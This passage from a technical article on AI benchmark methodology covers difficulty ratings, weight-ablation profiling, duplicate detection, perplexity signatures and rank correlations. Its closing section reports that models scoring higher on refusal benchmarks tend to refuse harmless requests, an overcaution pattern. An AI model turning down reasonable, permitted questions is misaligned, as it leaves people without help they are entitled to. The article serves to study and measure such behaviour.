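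The team also doesn't state how wide a range of levels counts as "measured". Under a stricter cut-off, a scale that a benchmark claims to measure could count as not measured, and a score could drop to zero. The individual profiles are more useful than the percentages because they show which levels are missing and which extra demands are large.

### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard for a model, they should help predict its success on new items. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a predictor that combines the results of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and unguessability to estimate the model's probability of success.

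They measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the table, "unseen tasks" means that the predictor trained without any items from the task, though it may have seen other tasks from the same benchmark. "Unseen benchmarks" means that it trained without any items from the benchmark. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

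| What the predictor uses | New items, seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

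The last row comes from the preprint and the others from the *Nature* version. The fine-tuned model took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time needed to produce the ratings.

The last column matters most for explaining why two benchmarks disagree. In that column, the full set of ratings beats a single question about overall difficulty by only about 0.05, and six ratings do almost as well as nineteen. A team that wants to predict scores could therefore skip most of the labelling, although six ratings give a less detailed explanation.

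The predicted probabilities were off by an average of about 2 percentage points on unseen tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks. The error on a single benchmark can be larger, because overestimates on one benchmark can cancel underestimates on another when the items are pooled.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC on seen tasks, which is 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models. On unseen tasks, the AUROC is 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC is also not the percentage of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o gets 71% of the battery right, so predicting success every time would be correct 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

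GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, both when it rated the items itself and when DeepSeek-V3 rated them, with an AUROC of 0.88 in the second case. This suggests that GPT-4o was not the most predictable simply because it had rated the items.

The random forest doesn't use the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues also tried a direct comparison, subtracting each of an item's demands from the matching ability and combining the differences in a formula. This gave an AUROC of 0.76 and predicted probabilities that were off by about 11 points. The profiles are good for generating explanations but too crude to account for a gap of a few points.

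### Damaging a model to see what a benchmark needs

Benchmark Profiling, the method that Kim and colleagues used on CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open, starts with a model's internal workings. The team had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities. The temporal reasoning questions are about the order or length of events, and the deduction questions are about what follows from stated premises. Ten volunteers matched a sample of the questions to the abilities. They chose the intended ability 92% of the time overall, but only 74% of the time for the least clear one.

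The next step is to find the weights that matter most for each set of questions. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and the importance of a weight θ is

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

L is the loss, which measures the model's error on the questions. The derivative is how fast the loss changes with the weight θ, and multiplying it by θ estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

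Kim and colleagues then set the most important 1.024% of weights to zero, counting only those in the network's feed-forward layers. Doing this separately for each ability produced ten damaged copies of the model. They ran the original and every copy on ten benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score (AIS) for each pair of ability and benchmark:

AIS = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

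Suppose a model gets 65% on a four-option test and 61% after the damage. The AIS is (65 − 61) / (65 − 25) = 0.10, so the model lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing. A negative AIS means the damaged copy did better than the original.

The effect of zeroing weights depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Zeroing the feed-forward weights for recalling details from a passage reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on the arithmetic test GSM8K from 77% to 74%. When the selection also included weights in the attention layers, which connect the words of a text, the score fell to 10%, and a sample answer turned into a repetitive string of numbers. The team therefore zeroed weights only in the feed-forward layers.

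Although LogiQA is a test of logical reasoning, deduction ranked only fifth of the ten abilities for Llama, with an AIS of 0.019. Temporal reasoning and commonsense reasoning each had an AIS of 0.033. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark relies on deduction only modestly.

The differences are too small to support strong conclusions. Even if Llama had scored 100% before the damage, the gap between 0.033 and 0.019 would equal about 1.1 percentage points under the formula, or 11 questions on a 1,000-item test. If 5% of answers differed between the two damaged copies, the standard error of that gap would be 0.7 points.

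At least two of the published AIS values also don't match the paper's formula. After the damage to passage recall, Llama's score on NQ-Open fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an AIS of 0.33, but the paper's table has 0.088. On GSM8K, the formula gives 0.05 and the table has 0.072. On both benchmarks, the two abilities that can be checked rank in the same order by the formula as in the table, so the table's rankings may be right even if its values aren't.

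Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and compared the profiles using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, which they take as broad agreement. But two unrelated profiles, filled with random numbers and rescaled in the same way, would score roughly 0.75 to 0.8. An average of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that different models depend on the same abilities.

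All three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). Abilities may be distributed differently across the weights of larger models, and outsiders can't use the method on models whose weights are private. The questions that define the abilities are also synthetic and have four answer options, so some of the selected weights may be involved in handling that format rather than in the intended ability.

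### What the methods can show about cause

ADeLe rates the demand levels of an item, which are the same whichever model attempts it. Benchmark Profiling measures how one model depends on some of its own weights. Its impact scores would therefore differ between two models that solve the same item in different ways, for example if one recalls the answer and the other works it out.

Successfully predicting a model's failure on an item doesn't show which demand caused it. According to the preprint, comparing abilities with demands allows causal explanations. For example, if an item requires level 4 in logic and a model's ability is 2, weak logic would explain its failure. But the evidence is a correlation across existing items, in which demands tend to rise together. Leaving atypicality, volume and unguessability out of the predictor reduces its AUROC on seen tasks only from 0.84 to 0.83, because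 the other ratings carry much of the same information.

An experiment could test whether an item's demands cause changes in success. Researchers could write a second version of each of 100 items, changing only one demand, for example by adding irrelevant details that the solver has to ignore. If success falls by about as much as the curve for identifying relevant information predicts, the causal explanation becomes much more credible. They should check that the other demands stayed the same, because adding details also makes a question longer, which increases its volume.

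Benchmark Profiling intervenes on the model by setting certain weights to zero. Nothing else changes, so this causes the fall in score. Attributing the fall to the loss of an ability requires a further assumption, that those weights serve mainly that ability. One way to test this assumption is to remove the same number of randomly chosen weights, or weights important for multiple-choice questions in general, and see whether the scores fall by less. The AIS formula doesn't subtract such a baseline.

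The results for NQ-Open give reason to doubt the assumption. Its questions come without a passage, so stored knowledge should matter most. But in the table, spatial and temporal reasoning score highest (both 0.094), followed by recall from a passage (0.088) and long-term knowledge (0.086). The weights selected for "recall from a passage" must also have some other function.

This also weakens Kim and colleagues' explanation for the 59-point gap between CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open. The impact scores do suggest that Llama uses somewhat different weights for the two tests, but they don't show how much of each ability an item requires. A model could score very differently on two benchmarks that depend equally on stored knowledge if one tests common facts and the other tests rare ones. Demand levels are better suited to that comparison, although they can't correct for NQ-Open's strict scoring rule.

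LogiQA provides a partial check on both methods, because ADeLe's Civil Service Examination benchmark consists of 408 LogiQA items, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. Both methods suggest that LogiQA tests more than logic, but they differ on what else it tests. The ADeLe Team's chart lists knowledge of applied and social sciences, while Benchmark Profiling points to time and common sense. ADeLe couldn't have identified time, because it has no scale for it. Two methods that start with different lists of abilities will often produce different profiles, even if both work well.

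### Rubrics for text and agent tasks

Zhou and colleagues designed version 1.0 for text, and they list navigation, images and robotics among its gaps. They also say that the battery has few items that require interaction or adapting decisions to events. The good results on unseen tasks are therefore not evidence that the ratings would predict whether an agent succeeds at fixing software or running a shop.

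Some scales should also apply to tasks where the model uses tools. Volume estimates working time, and the ADeLe Team compares it to METR's measure of how long people take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. Logical reasoning and knowledge of computer science also matter for programming, with or without tools.

Agent tasks are harder to rate from their descriptions. A SWE-bench task may describe a bug in a few sentences, but most of the work can be finding the cause among thousands of files. The rater would need access to the code to rate the demand for attention or for identifying relevant information. It might even need to see a successful solution, since the description doesn't show which files matter.

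The demands also depend on the agent's tools. A search engine reduces the need for stored knowledge but requires the agent to judge sources. Limits on steps and cost matter too, as Claude Sonnet 4's two scores on SWE-bench Pro showed. The task descriptions were the same in both runs, so ratings based only on those descriptions couldn't explain any of the difference in scores.

New rubrics would probably have to cover planning over many steps, recovering from errors and keeping track of what the agent has already tried. Unguessability would also need a different definition, because blind guessing almost never fixes a bug, but lenient tests can accept an incomplete fix.

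Benchmark Profiling needs no rubrics, so it could in principle profile any agent benchmark with automatic scoring. But the models small enough to keep the compute low tend to fail long tasks. If a model solves 4% of tasks before the damage and 3% afterwards, the AIS is 0.25, even though the difference is one task in a hundred.

Researchers who want to use ADeLe's rubrics for agents can first test them on a small scale. A language model and several people could rate about 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with the same tools and limits written into every task description. If the ratings agree, the researchers can train a predictor on one benchmark and test it on the other. To justify the extra labelling, this predictor should beat one that uses only the estimated human working time.

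## Finding questions and content that benchmarks share

SeaEval, a benchmark of cultural knowledge and reasoning, has a set of questions about the United States. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that about 100 of them also appear word for word in MMLU. If a model does well on both sets, the second result adds little evidence, because much of it comes from the same questions.

People use "overlap" to mean three things. Two benchmarks can share items, which you can find by searching the text. They can also have similar content, with different questions about the same subject, and finding that requires a measure of meaning. Finally, they can depend on the same learned material, so that the same parts of a model's training help it on both, even if the questions look nothing alike. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers infer it from how models behave.

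Shared items matter because they make scores agree for a trivial reason. Suppose two benchmarks have 500 items each and share 250, and a model answers the shared items the same way both times. Any luck on those items affects both scores. With s shared items, the correlation between the scores' random errors is

correlation = s / √(n₁ × n₂) = 250 / 500 = 0.5

Averaging the two scores counts the shared items twice. If m is the number of times each distinct question appears, the average is only as precise as a test with this many independent items:

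effective n = n² / sum of m² = 1,000² / (250 × 2² + 500 × 1²) ≈ 667

Shared items have the opposite effect on the gap between the scores. Luck on those items cancels out, so the earlier formula overstates the gap's standard error by about 41%.

Double counting can also change a leaderboard. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) combined scores from 148 benchmarks into a ranking of 354 model configurations, then listed some benchmarks again with the same scores. With equal weights, the repeats moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced that average to 0.63. The new weights predicted rankings on other benchmarks about as well as equal weights did, so their advantage is that they reduce the effect of double counting.

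### Searching for duplicates

The search starts with normalising the text, for example by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces. For multiple-choice items, sorting the answer options also helps, because a reprint may shuffle them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) did this for TMMLU+, a set of 23,072 multiple-choice items in Traditional Chinese, and found 821 groups of identical items. Keeping one item from each group would remove 899 items, or 3.9% of the set. In one group, the answer key gave 5 for one copy of a chemistry question and 7 for the other. The audit also found 136 test items in the parts of the dataset reserved for training, validation and worked examples, so a prompt with worked examples could include the test question itself.

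Exact matching misses questions with small changes. To find these, software can cut each text into shingles, which are overlapping pieces of a fixed length, and compute the Jaccard similarity:

J = number of shingles in both texts / number of shingles in either text

Without capitals and spaces, "What is 7 + 5?" and "What is 7 + 6?" become "whatis7+5?" and "whatis7+6?". Each has eight three-character shingles, starting with "wha", "hat" and "ati". The texts share six shingles, and each has two of its own, so J = 6/10 = 0.6.

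With eight-character shingles, the same pair scores only 1/5 = 0.2, so shingle length matters a lot for short questions, though less for long ones. If you change one digit in the middle of a 300-character word problem, the similarity is still 0.95, although the answer may be different. A model that solves one version can probably solve the other, so the two provide little separate evidence even though they are different items.

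Embeddings can find paraphrases that share few words. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. But embeddings can miss pairs that a comparison of wording finds. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compared 420 newly generated questions with three benchmarks and labelled five pairs as duplicates. The embedding search found four of them, and a comparison of wording found the fifth.

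Matches above a similarity threshold still need to be read. In a search of training data, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that a substantial portion of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates in meaning, which implies that others were not. Reading pairs just above and just below the threshold shows whether it is set sensibly.

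It is also safer to group linked items before deleting any. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, go through a benchmark in order and drop each item that is too similar to an earlier one. Their formula compares each item with all earlier ones, including those already dropped. If B resembles A, and C resembles B but not A, the filter drops both B and C, possibly leaving nothing like C. The filter also drops an item if models tend to get both it and an earlier item right or both wrong. This makes sense for shortening a test, but it doesn't show that two questions are the same.

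### What BenchHub's search found

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* used embeddings to search BenchHub's English benchmarks and found 285 pairs of items from different benchmarks with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The two items were identical in nearly every pair, and almost all the pairs came from three combinations of benchmarks. The percentages below use the number of items in BenchHub and assume that each item belongs to only one pair.

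| Benchmarks | Identical pairs | Share of first benchmark | Share of second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaEval (275 items) and MMLU (14,042) | About 100 | 36% | 0.7% |
| GSM8K (1,319) and ToolQA (1,545) | About 100 | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| MATH (4,521) and MMLU (14,042) | About 80 | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The same shared questions can therefore affect one benchmark much more than another. The 100 questions that SeaEval and MMLU share could change a model's SeaEval score by up to 36 points, but its MMLU score by at most 0.7. A large benchmark can even contain every question in a small one, with those questions making up only a tiny part of it. Jaccard similarity doesn't show this difference because it gives a single number for both benchmarks, in this case only 0.007. It's better to report the shared questions as a percentage of each benchmark.

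Benchmarks that share questions can still test models differently. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, while ToolQA tests whether a model can answer questions with the help of external tools. The two share 100 questions, so any difference in a model's scores on those questions must come from the tools, the prompt, the scoring or chance, rather than the content. It is therefore worth comparing a model's results on the shared questions before removing them.

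BenchHub limits duplicates by placing items on a two-dimensional map according to their meaning and sampling evenly across it, so it rarely picks close neighbours. To test this, the team added 60 copies and rewordings of ten questions to 7,715 mathematics items. Samples drawn this way contained at most one duplicate, while random samples of more than 1,250 items often contained more than five. The method is useful for building a new test set, but it would distort a measurement of an existing benchmark's composition because it gives rare topics more weight than they had in the original data.

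### Benchmarks built from older ones

Some benchmarks share questions by design. MMLU-Pro includes many questions from MMLU, but it leaves out easy ones and has up to ten answer options per question instead of four. A search that compares questions together with their options would miss these matches, so it should also compare the questions alone. A model can score differently on the two versions of a question because extra options make guessing harder.

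Translations are harder to find by comparing characters. An English text search, for example, would find none of Global MMLU's translated questions. Checking the documentation is often a quicker way to find such relationships, including the one between LogiQA and ADeLe's Civil Service Examination benchmark.

Lin and Lin use this kind of information to group benchmarks that share question sources into families. When they test how well a ranking predicts results on a benchmark, they leave out that benchmark's whole family. Otherwise, a score on MMLU could help predict a score on MMLU-Pro partly because the two share questions.

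### Repeated questions and error bars

Near-duplicates within one benchmark also make its score look more precise than it is. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight-character shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.80 to look for near-duplicates among 200 queries that test whether models give out hazardous chemical and biological information. No two queries were identical, but 38 were redundant. All 38 came from one source of questions about laboratory protocols, whose 66 queries formed only 28 groups.

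That leaves 162 distinct queries. An interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11, so a margin of 5 points should be about 5.6 points.

This correction is right if each group counts once in the average. In a plain average of all 200 queries, larger groups count more, and the largest here has 12 queries. If all queries in a group always had the same result, the formula for effective n would give 200²/486, or about 82 independent queries, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The actual factor for a plain average depends on how similar the results within each group are.

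The repeats also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned nothing for 23.0% of the 200 queries, but 28.4% when Jin and colleagues counted each group of repeated queries once. Both figures correspond to 46 queries, so all 46 must lie outside the repeated groups. The repeats had given extra weight to a type of question the model was willing to answer. Counting each group once hardly changed the ranking of the models.

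For groups of equal size, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a simpler formula:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Even a weak correlation matters if the groups are large. With 25 items per group and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of items is 29% of the total. Miller's formula for grouped items is more convenient when groups vary in size, because it estimates the dependence from the results.

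*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation between questions from the same rule averages about 0.9. Its several thousand questions therefore give only as much information as about 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. The three best models score within a point of each other, and a rule-by-rule comparison found no clear difference in any of the four closest pairs of models.

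### Similar content without shared questions

Two benchmarks can cover the same material without sharing a question. They are not duplicates, because each provides new evidence, but their results may still be similar. Berriche and colleagues compared content and results across 23 cybersecurity tasks. They removed standard instructions from the questions, because those can make unrelated tasks look alike, then averaged the embeddings for each task. Similarity between these averages explained about 27% of the variation in how closely two tasks agreed in ranking models, so most of that variation must have other causes.

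*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, to record which features each benchmark activates. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH activates. This may be because the competition problems in MATH require most of the skills needed for the elementary ones in GSM8K, and many more.

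However, the two percentages imply that MATH activates about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K, which explains part of the asymmetry. Even if MATH activated all of GSM8K's features, GSM8K could activate no more than 16% of MATH's. Adding items to a benchmark can increase the number of features it activates but not reduce it, so a fair comparison should use the same number of items from each.

*Qwen-Scope* suggests that a set of tests containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be reasonable for strong models. But weak models might fail nearly all of MATH's problems, and then only GSM8K, the easier test, could distinguish between them.

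### Benchmark signatures

In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much benchmarks depend on the same learned material. They used 32 models and 89 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are subjects in MMLU or tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tests.

The method relies on perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity suggests the model has learned from similar text, so the pattern of low and high values across many texts may show what it has learned.

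The team took ordinary text from RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other material. For 16.9 million tokens, they recorded each model's perplexity given up to 30 preceding words. For each benchmark, they ranked the tokens by the correlation between the models' perplexity and their scores, and kept the top and bottom 1%. They then built a regression from these roughly 340,000 candidates, adding one token at a time until another token no longer improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The selected tokens, usually about 30, and their preceding text form the benchmark's signature.

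To compare two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues averaged each model's perplexity on each benchmark's signature, after adjusting for models that have high perplexity on everything. They then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of averages. A high correlation means that the same models predict both signatures relatively well.

Similarity between questions mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 whether or not two benchmarks belonged to the same category, but signature overlap differed by category. It was 42% higher within science and engineering than across categories, 41% higher within social science and 21% higher within reasoning. Within the humanities it was 46% lower, which the team attributes to the variety of cultures and countries in those tests. Mathematics and logic had an overlap of 0.21, twice the average of 0.105 for different types of ability, while coding overlapped little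 with anything else.

Signatures also seem less sensitive to question format than score correlations are. Model scores correlated more strongly between benchmarks that had the same question format or came from the same family.

The comparison with question similarity isn't entirely fair. According to the published procedure, the team joined all the smaller benchmark's questions into one text and cut it off at the embedding model's maximum length. Such models usually read no more than a few hundred words, so only the first few questions would have affected the embedding. Averaging the embeddings of individual questions, as Berriche and colleagues did, might have separated the categories better.

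Some of the overlap also arises because the list of benchmarks includes both MMLU's overall scores for science, social science and the humanities and the scores for individual subjects within them. For example, the overall science score and the physics score share questions, which could raise the measured overlap within science.

### Can 32 models support the selection?

The method's weak point is that it selects from millions of tokens using only 32 models. The paper reports reducing a pool of 8.45 billion tokens to one fiftieth, leaving 16.9 million. One fiftieth of 8.45 billion is 169 million, so the original pool was probably 845 million. The selection problem is severe even with 16.9 million tokens. If they were all independent random noise, the best one would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with the 32 models' scores. Keeping only the top and bottom 1% doesn't prevent this, because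 the filter would keep just as many tokens if none were informative.

The regression has a similar problem. With about 30 tokens and 32 models, it can fit almost any set of scores. A useful test is therefore how well it predicts models that it wasn't fitted to. Wu and colleagues report these average errors for the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Refitting the benchmark's own signature | 2.1 points |
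| Own signature, leaving out one model at a time | 7.6 points |
| Average score of the other models | 18.1 points |
| Another benchmark's signature | 22.3 points |

The increase in error from 2.1 to 7.6 points suggests a lot of overfitting, but 7.6 is still much better than 18.1. The paper doesn't say whether the team reselected the tokens each time it left out a model. If not, the model being predicted had already helped choose the tokens, and 7.6 is too low. A stricter test with two new models gave errors of 6.8 and 7.2 points, so the signatures seem to predict scores. But both models have close relatives among the original 32, which makes them easier to predict.

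Predicting scores doesn't show that a signature is specific to one benchmark. The 32 models range from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 27B, so a single measure of general ability would probably also predict their scores much better than guessing the average score would. Wu and colleagues take the 22.3-point error from using another benchmark's signature as evidence against this explanation. But with about 30 predictors fitted to so few models, predictions for a new model can be poor even if each predictor contains useful information about general ability. A better comparison would be to predict each score from the model's average on the other benchmarks.

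The pattern of overlaps is more stable than the choice of tokens. Two other selection methods produced similar patterns, which had correlations of about 0.76 with the original. Switching to a different text collection, Dolma, gave a correlation of 0.895. But both checks used the same models, so neither shows whether the pattern would hold for other models.

The small number of models also makes the overlaps uncertain. A single correlation of 0.21 across 32 models has a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.52. The figure for mathematics and logic is an average over several pairs of benchmarks, but averaging reduces the uncertainty only partly because every pair uses the same models. The team's significance tests resampled pairs of benchmarks rather than models, so they don't account for this uncertainty.

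A direct test would split a larger set of models into two groups from different developers, build the signatures separately in each group, and compare the overlaps. The result would be much more convincing if mathematics and logic were close in both groups and coding remained separate. Until someone does this, a high signature overlap is a reason to compare two benchmarks' questions, but not enough reason to drop either one.

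## Comparing how benchmarks rank the same models

Two benchmarks that test the same skill should rank the same models in roughly the same order, even if they share no questions. Diddee and colleagues call this expectation convergent validity, a term from the social sciences. Researchers usually check it with a rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on how high they score. For example, the six news chatbots rank in the same order with and without answer options, so the correlation is 1 despite the drop in accuracy. Rank correlations can therefore help explain why two leaderboards order models differently, but not why one model's score differs between two tests.

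### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on fifteen benchmarks. The table shows how the five models with the best overall averages did on two sets of competition mathematics.

| Model | OmniMath | Rank | AIME 2024 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 1 | 36.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 2 | 26.7 | 3 | 1 |
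| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.2 | 3 | 53.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.1 | 4 | 16.7 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.9 | 5 | 23.3 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares the models two at a time:

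τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. The DeepSeek model ranks below both Qwen3 models on OmniMath but above them on AIME, and Llama and Qwen2.5 also swap places. The two benchmarks therefore order three pairs differently and seven the same way, so Kendall's τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tau-b is a version of τ that adjusts for ties.

Kendall's τ is easier to interpret than Spearman's ρ, because the share of model pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of pairs changed order between subjects, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.41. Spearman's ρ is usually larger for the same data. If scores follow a normal distribution, a ρ of 0.73 corresponds to a τ of about 0.54, so the two measures need different thresholds for "high agreement".

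Five models are too few for a firm conclusion about whether two benchmarks agree. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with those of four other benchmarks. It reports a τ of 0.60 for LMArena, 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 for BrowseComp, and notes that none of these values is significant. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, of which 29 give a τ of at least 0.40, so a random ranking would agree that well 24% of the time. It would reach 0.60 or more 12% of the time.

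Errors in the scores also lower the correlation. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, Llama leads Qwen2.5 by two problems. If a benchmark's scores correlate at 0.7 with scores on a fresh set of similar questions, two such benchmarks of the same skill will correlate at only about 0.7. It therefore helps to measure each benchmark's consistency. Diddee and colleagues do this by comparing how models rank on a small sample of a benchmark with how they rank on the whole benchmark.

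### Which models to compare

τ between OmniMath and AIME rises from 0.4 with five models to 0.66 with all eleven of Qian and colleagues' models. The six added models have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of them do worse than the larger ones on both tests.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) found the same pattern across more than 50 benchmarks. Developers had long validated new benchmarks by correlating them with established ones, but they had no standard procedure. The paper proposed one, called benchmark agreement testing, and released software for it, BenchBench. In the paper's data, τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two tests of chat quality, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. Agreement was also lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models picked at random.

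A simple calculation shows why the range of models matters so much. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability that both benchmarks measure and a part specific to that benchmark. If V is the variance of the general ability among the models and S is the variance of the specific part, then

correlation = V / (V + S)

The same two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 in a varied group of models where V is four times S, but 0.2 in a group of similar models where V is a quarter of S.

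Release dates have the same effect. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks and reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark would put models released years apart in the same order. Its results for METR's time-horizon tests run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while its results for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

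Release dates can even hide what benchmarks contain. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, a LessWrong post, tried to group the benchmarks in Epoch's data by similarity. At first, the benchmarks clustered by release date, because that determined which models had taken them.

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. In *BenchScope*, scores on MATH and MuSR (a set of multi-step reasoning problems) have a correlation of +0.50 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188. The paper attributes most of the reversal to differences in model size. However, after adjusting for size, the correlations are still +0.32 and −0.63, so something else about the 188 models must matter. They are mostly well-known models, and a model can become well known by being very good at one thing. Leaving out models that are bad at both tests would by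 itself lower the correlation.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, sampled at random from the whole range, and also reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Someone choosing between leading models needs the figures for groups at the top of the ranking. Perlitz and colleagues note that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

### Which benchmark to compare with

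Measured agreement also depends on the choice of reference benchmark. Perlitz and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2, another test of chat quality, agreed closely with Chatbot Arena but only moderately with MT-Bench. They recommend combining several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging how often each model beats the others. Instead of setting a fixed threshold for agreement, they suggest checking whether a new benchmark agrees with the reference more or less than other benchmarks do.

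Combining benchmarks into one reference ranking only helps if they measure the same thing. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new harmful requests, ranked models by how often they responded safely, and compared this ranking with the safety scores on an existing leaderboard. Those scores average nine tests, seven of which check whether a model refuses harmful requests and two whether its output contains harmful language. The nine-test average had almost no correlation with the new ranking (τ = −0.016), while the seven refusal tests alone had a τ of 0.670 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.84).

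Deniz and colleagues explain that a model that refuses a lot writes little text for the other two tests to judge, so the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. This creates a composition effect, in which mixing the same scores differently changes the ranking. Mixing did less harm on HELM Safety, a separate leaderboard with ten models in common, where the full average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than the refusal tests alone did (0.600 and 0.511).

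### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its developers said it measured. Seventeen were capability benchmarks, with labels such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were safety benchmarks, with labels such as refusal, bias and privacy.

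The study dropped eight benchmarks and analysed the other 48. On four of the eight, the best model scored barely above the median. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results, mostly because of answer formats. In bAbI, one of these four, models are told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items have two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Comparing rankings with HELM's is a useful but weak check. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six, and HELM had results for only 14 of the benchmarks.

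Two **capability benchmarks** with the same label, such as "reasoning", ranked models about as similarly as two with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". Excluding summarisation, the average Spearman correlations for same-label and different-label pairs were equal to two decimal places. Narrower labels might have separated the benchmarks better, since "reasoning" covers school arithmetic, law-school logic puzzles and matching product records.

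Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the same models differently. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs for refusal, bias and safety detection had correlations near or below zero. Answers to individual items showed the same pattern. An item response theory (IRT) model with a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair predicted held-out answers better than one with a single shared ability, by 0.012 AUROC for capability pairs and 0.032 for safety pairs.

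Models that scored higher on **refusal** benchmarks tended to score lower on **over-refusal** benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42. Refusal benchmarks give higher scores for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks give higher scores for answering harmless requests that only look dangerous. A buyer who picks the model with the best refusal score is therefore likely to get one that also turns down reasonable questions.

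The item-level test favoured separate abilities for refusal and over-refusal more strongly than for any other pair of concepts. A single tendency to refuse, strong in some AI models and weak in others, could also produce this result, because the single-ability model can't represent an ability that raises one score and lowers the other. The team reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour for this reason, but doesn't mention doing so for over-refusal.

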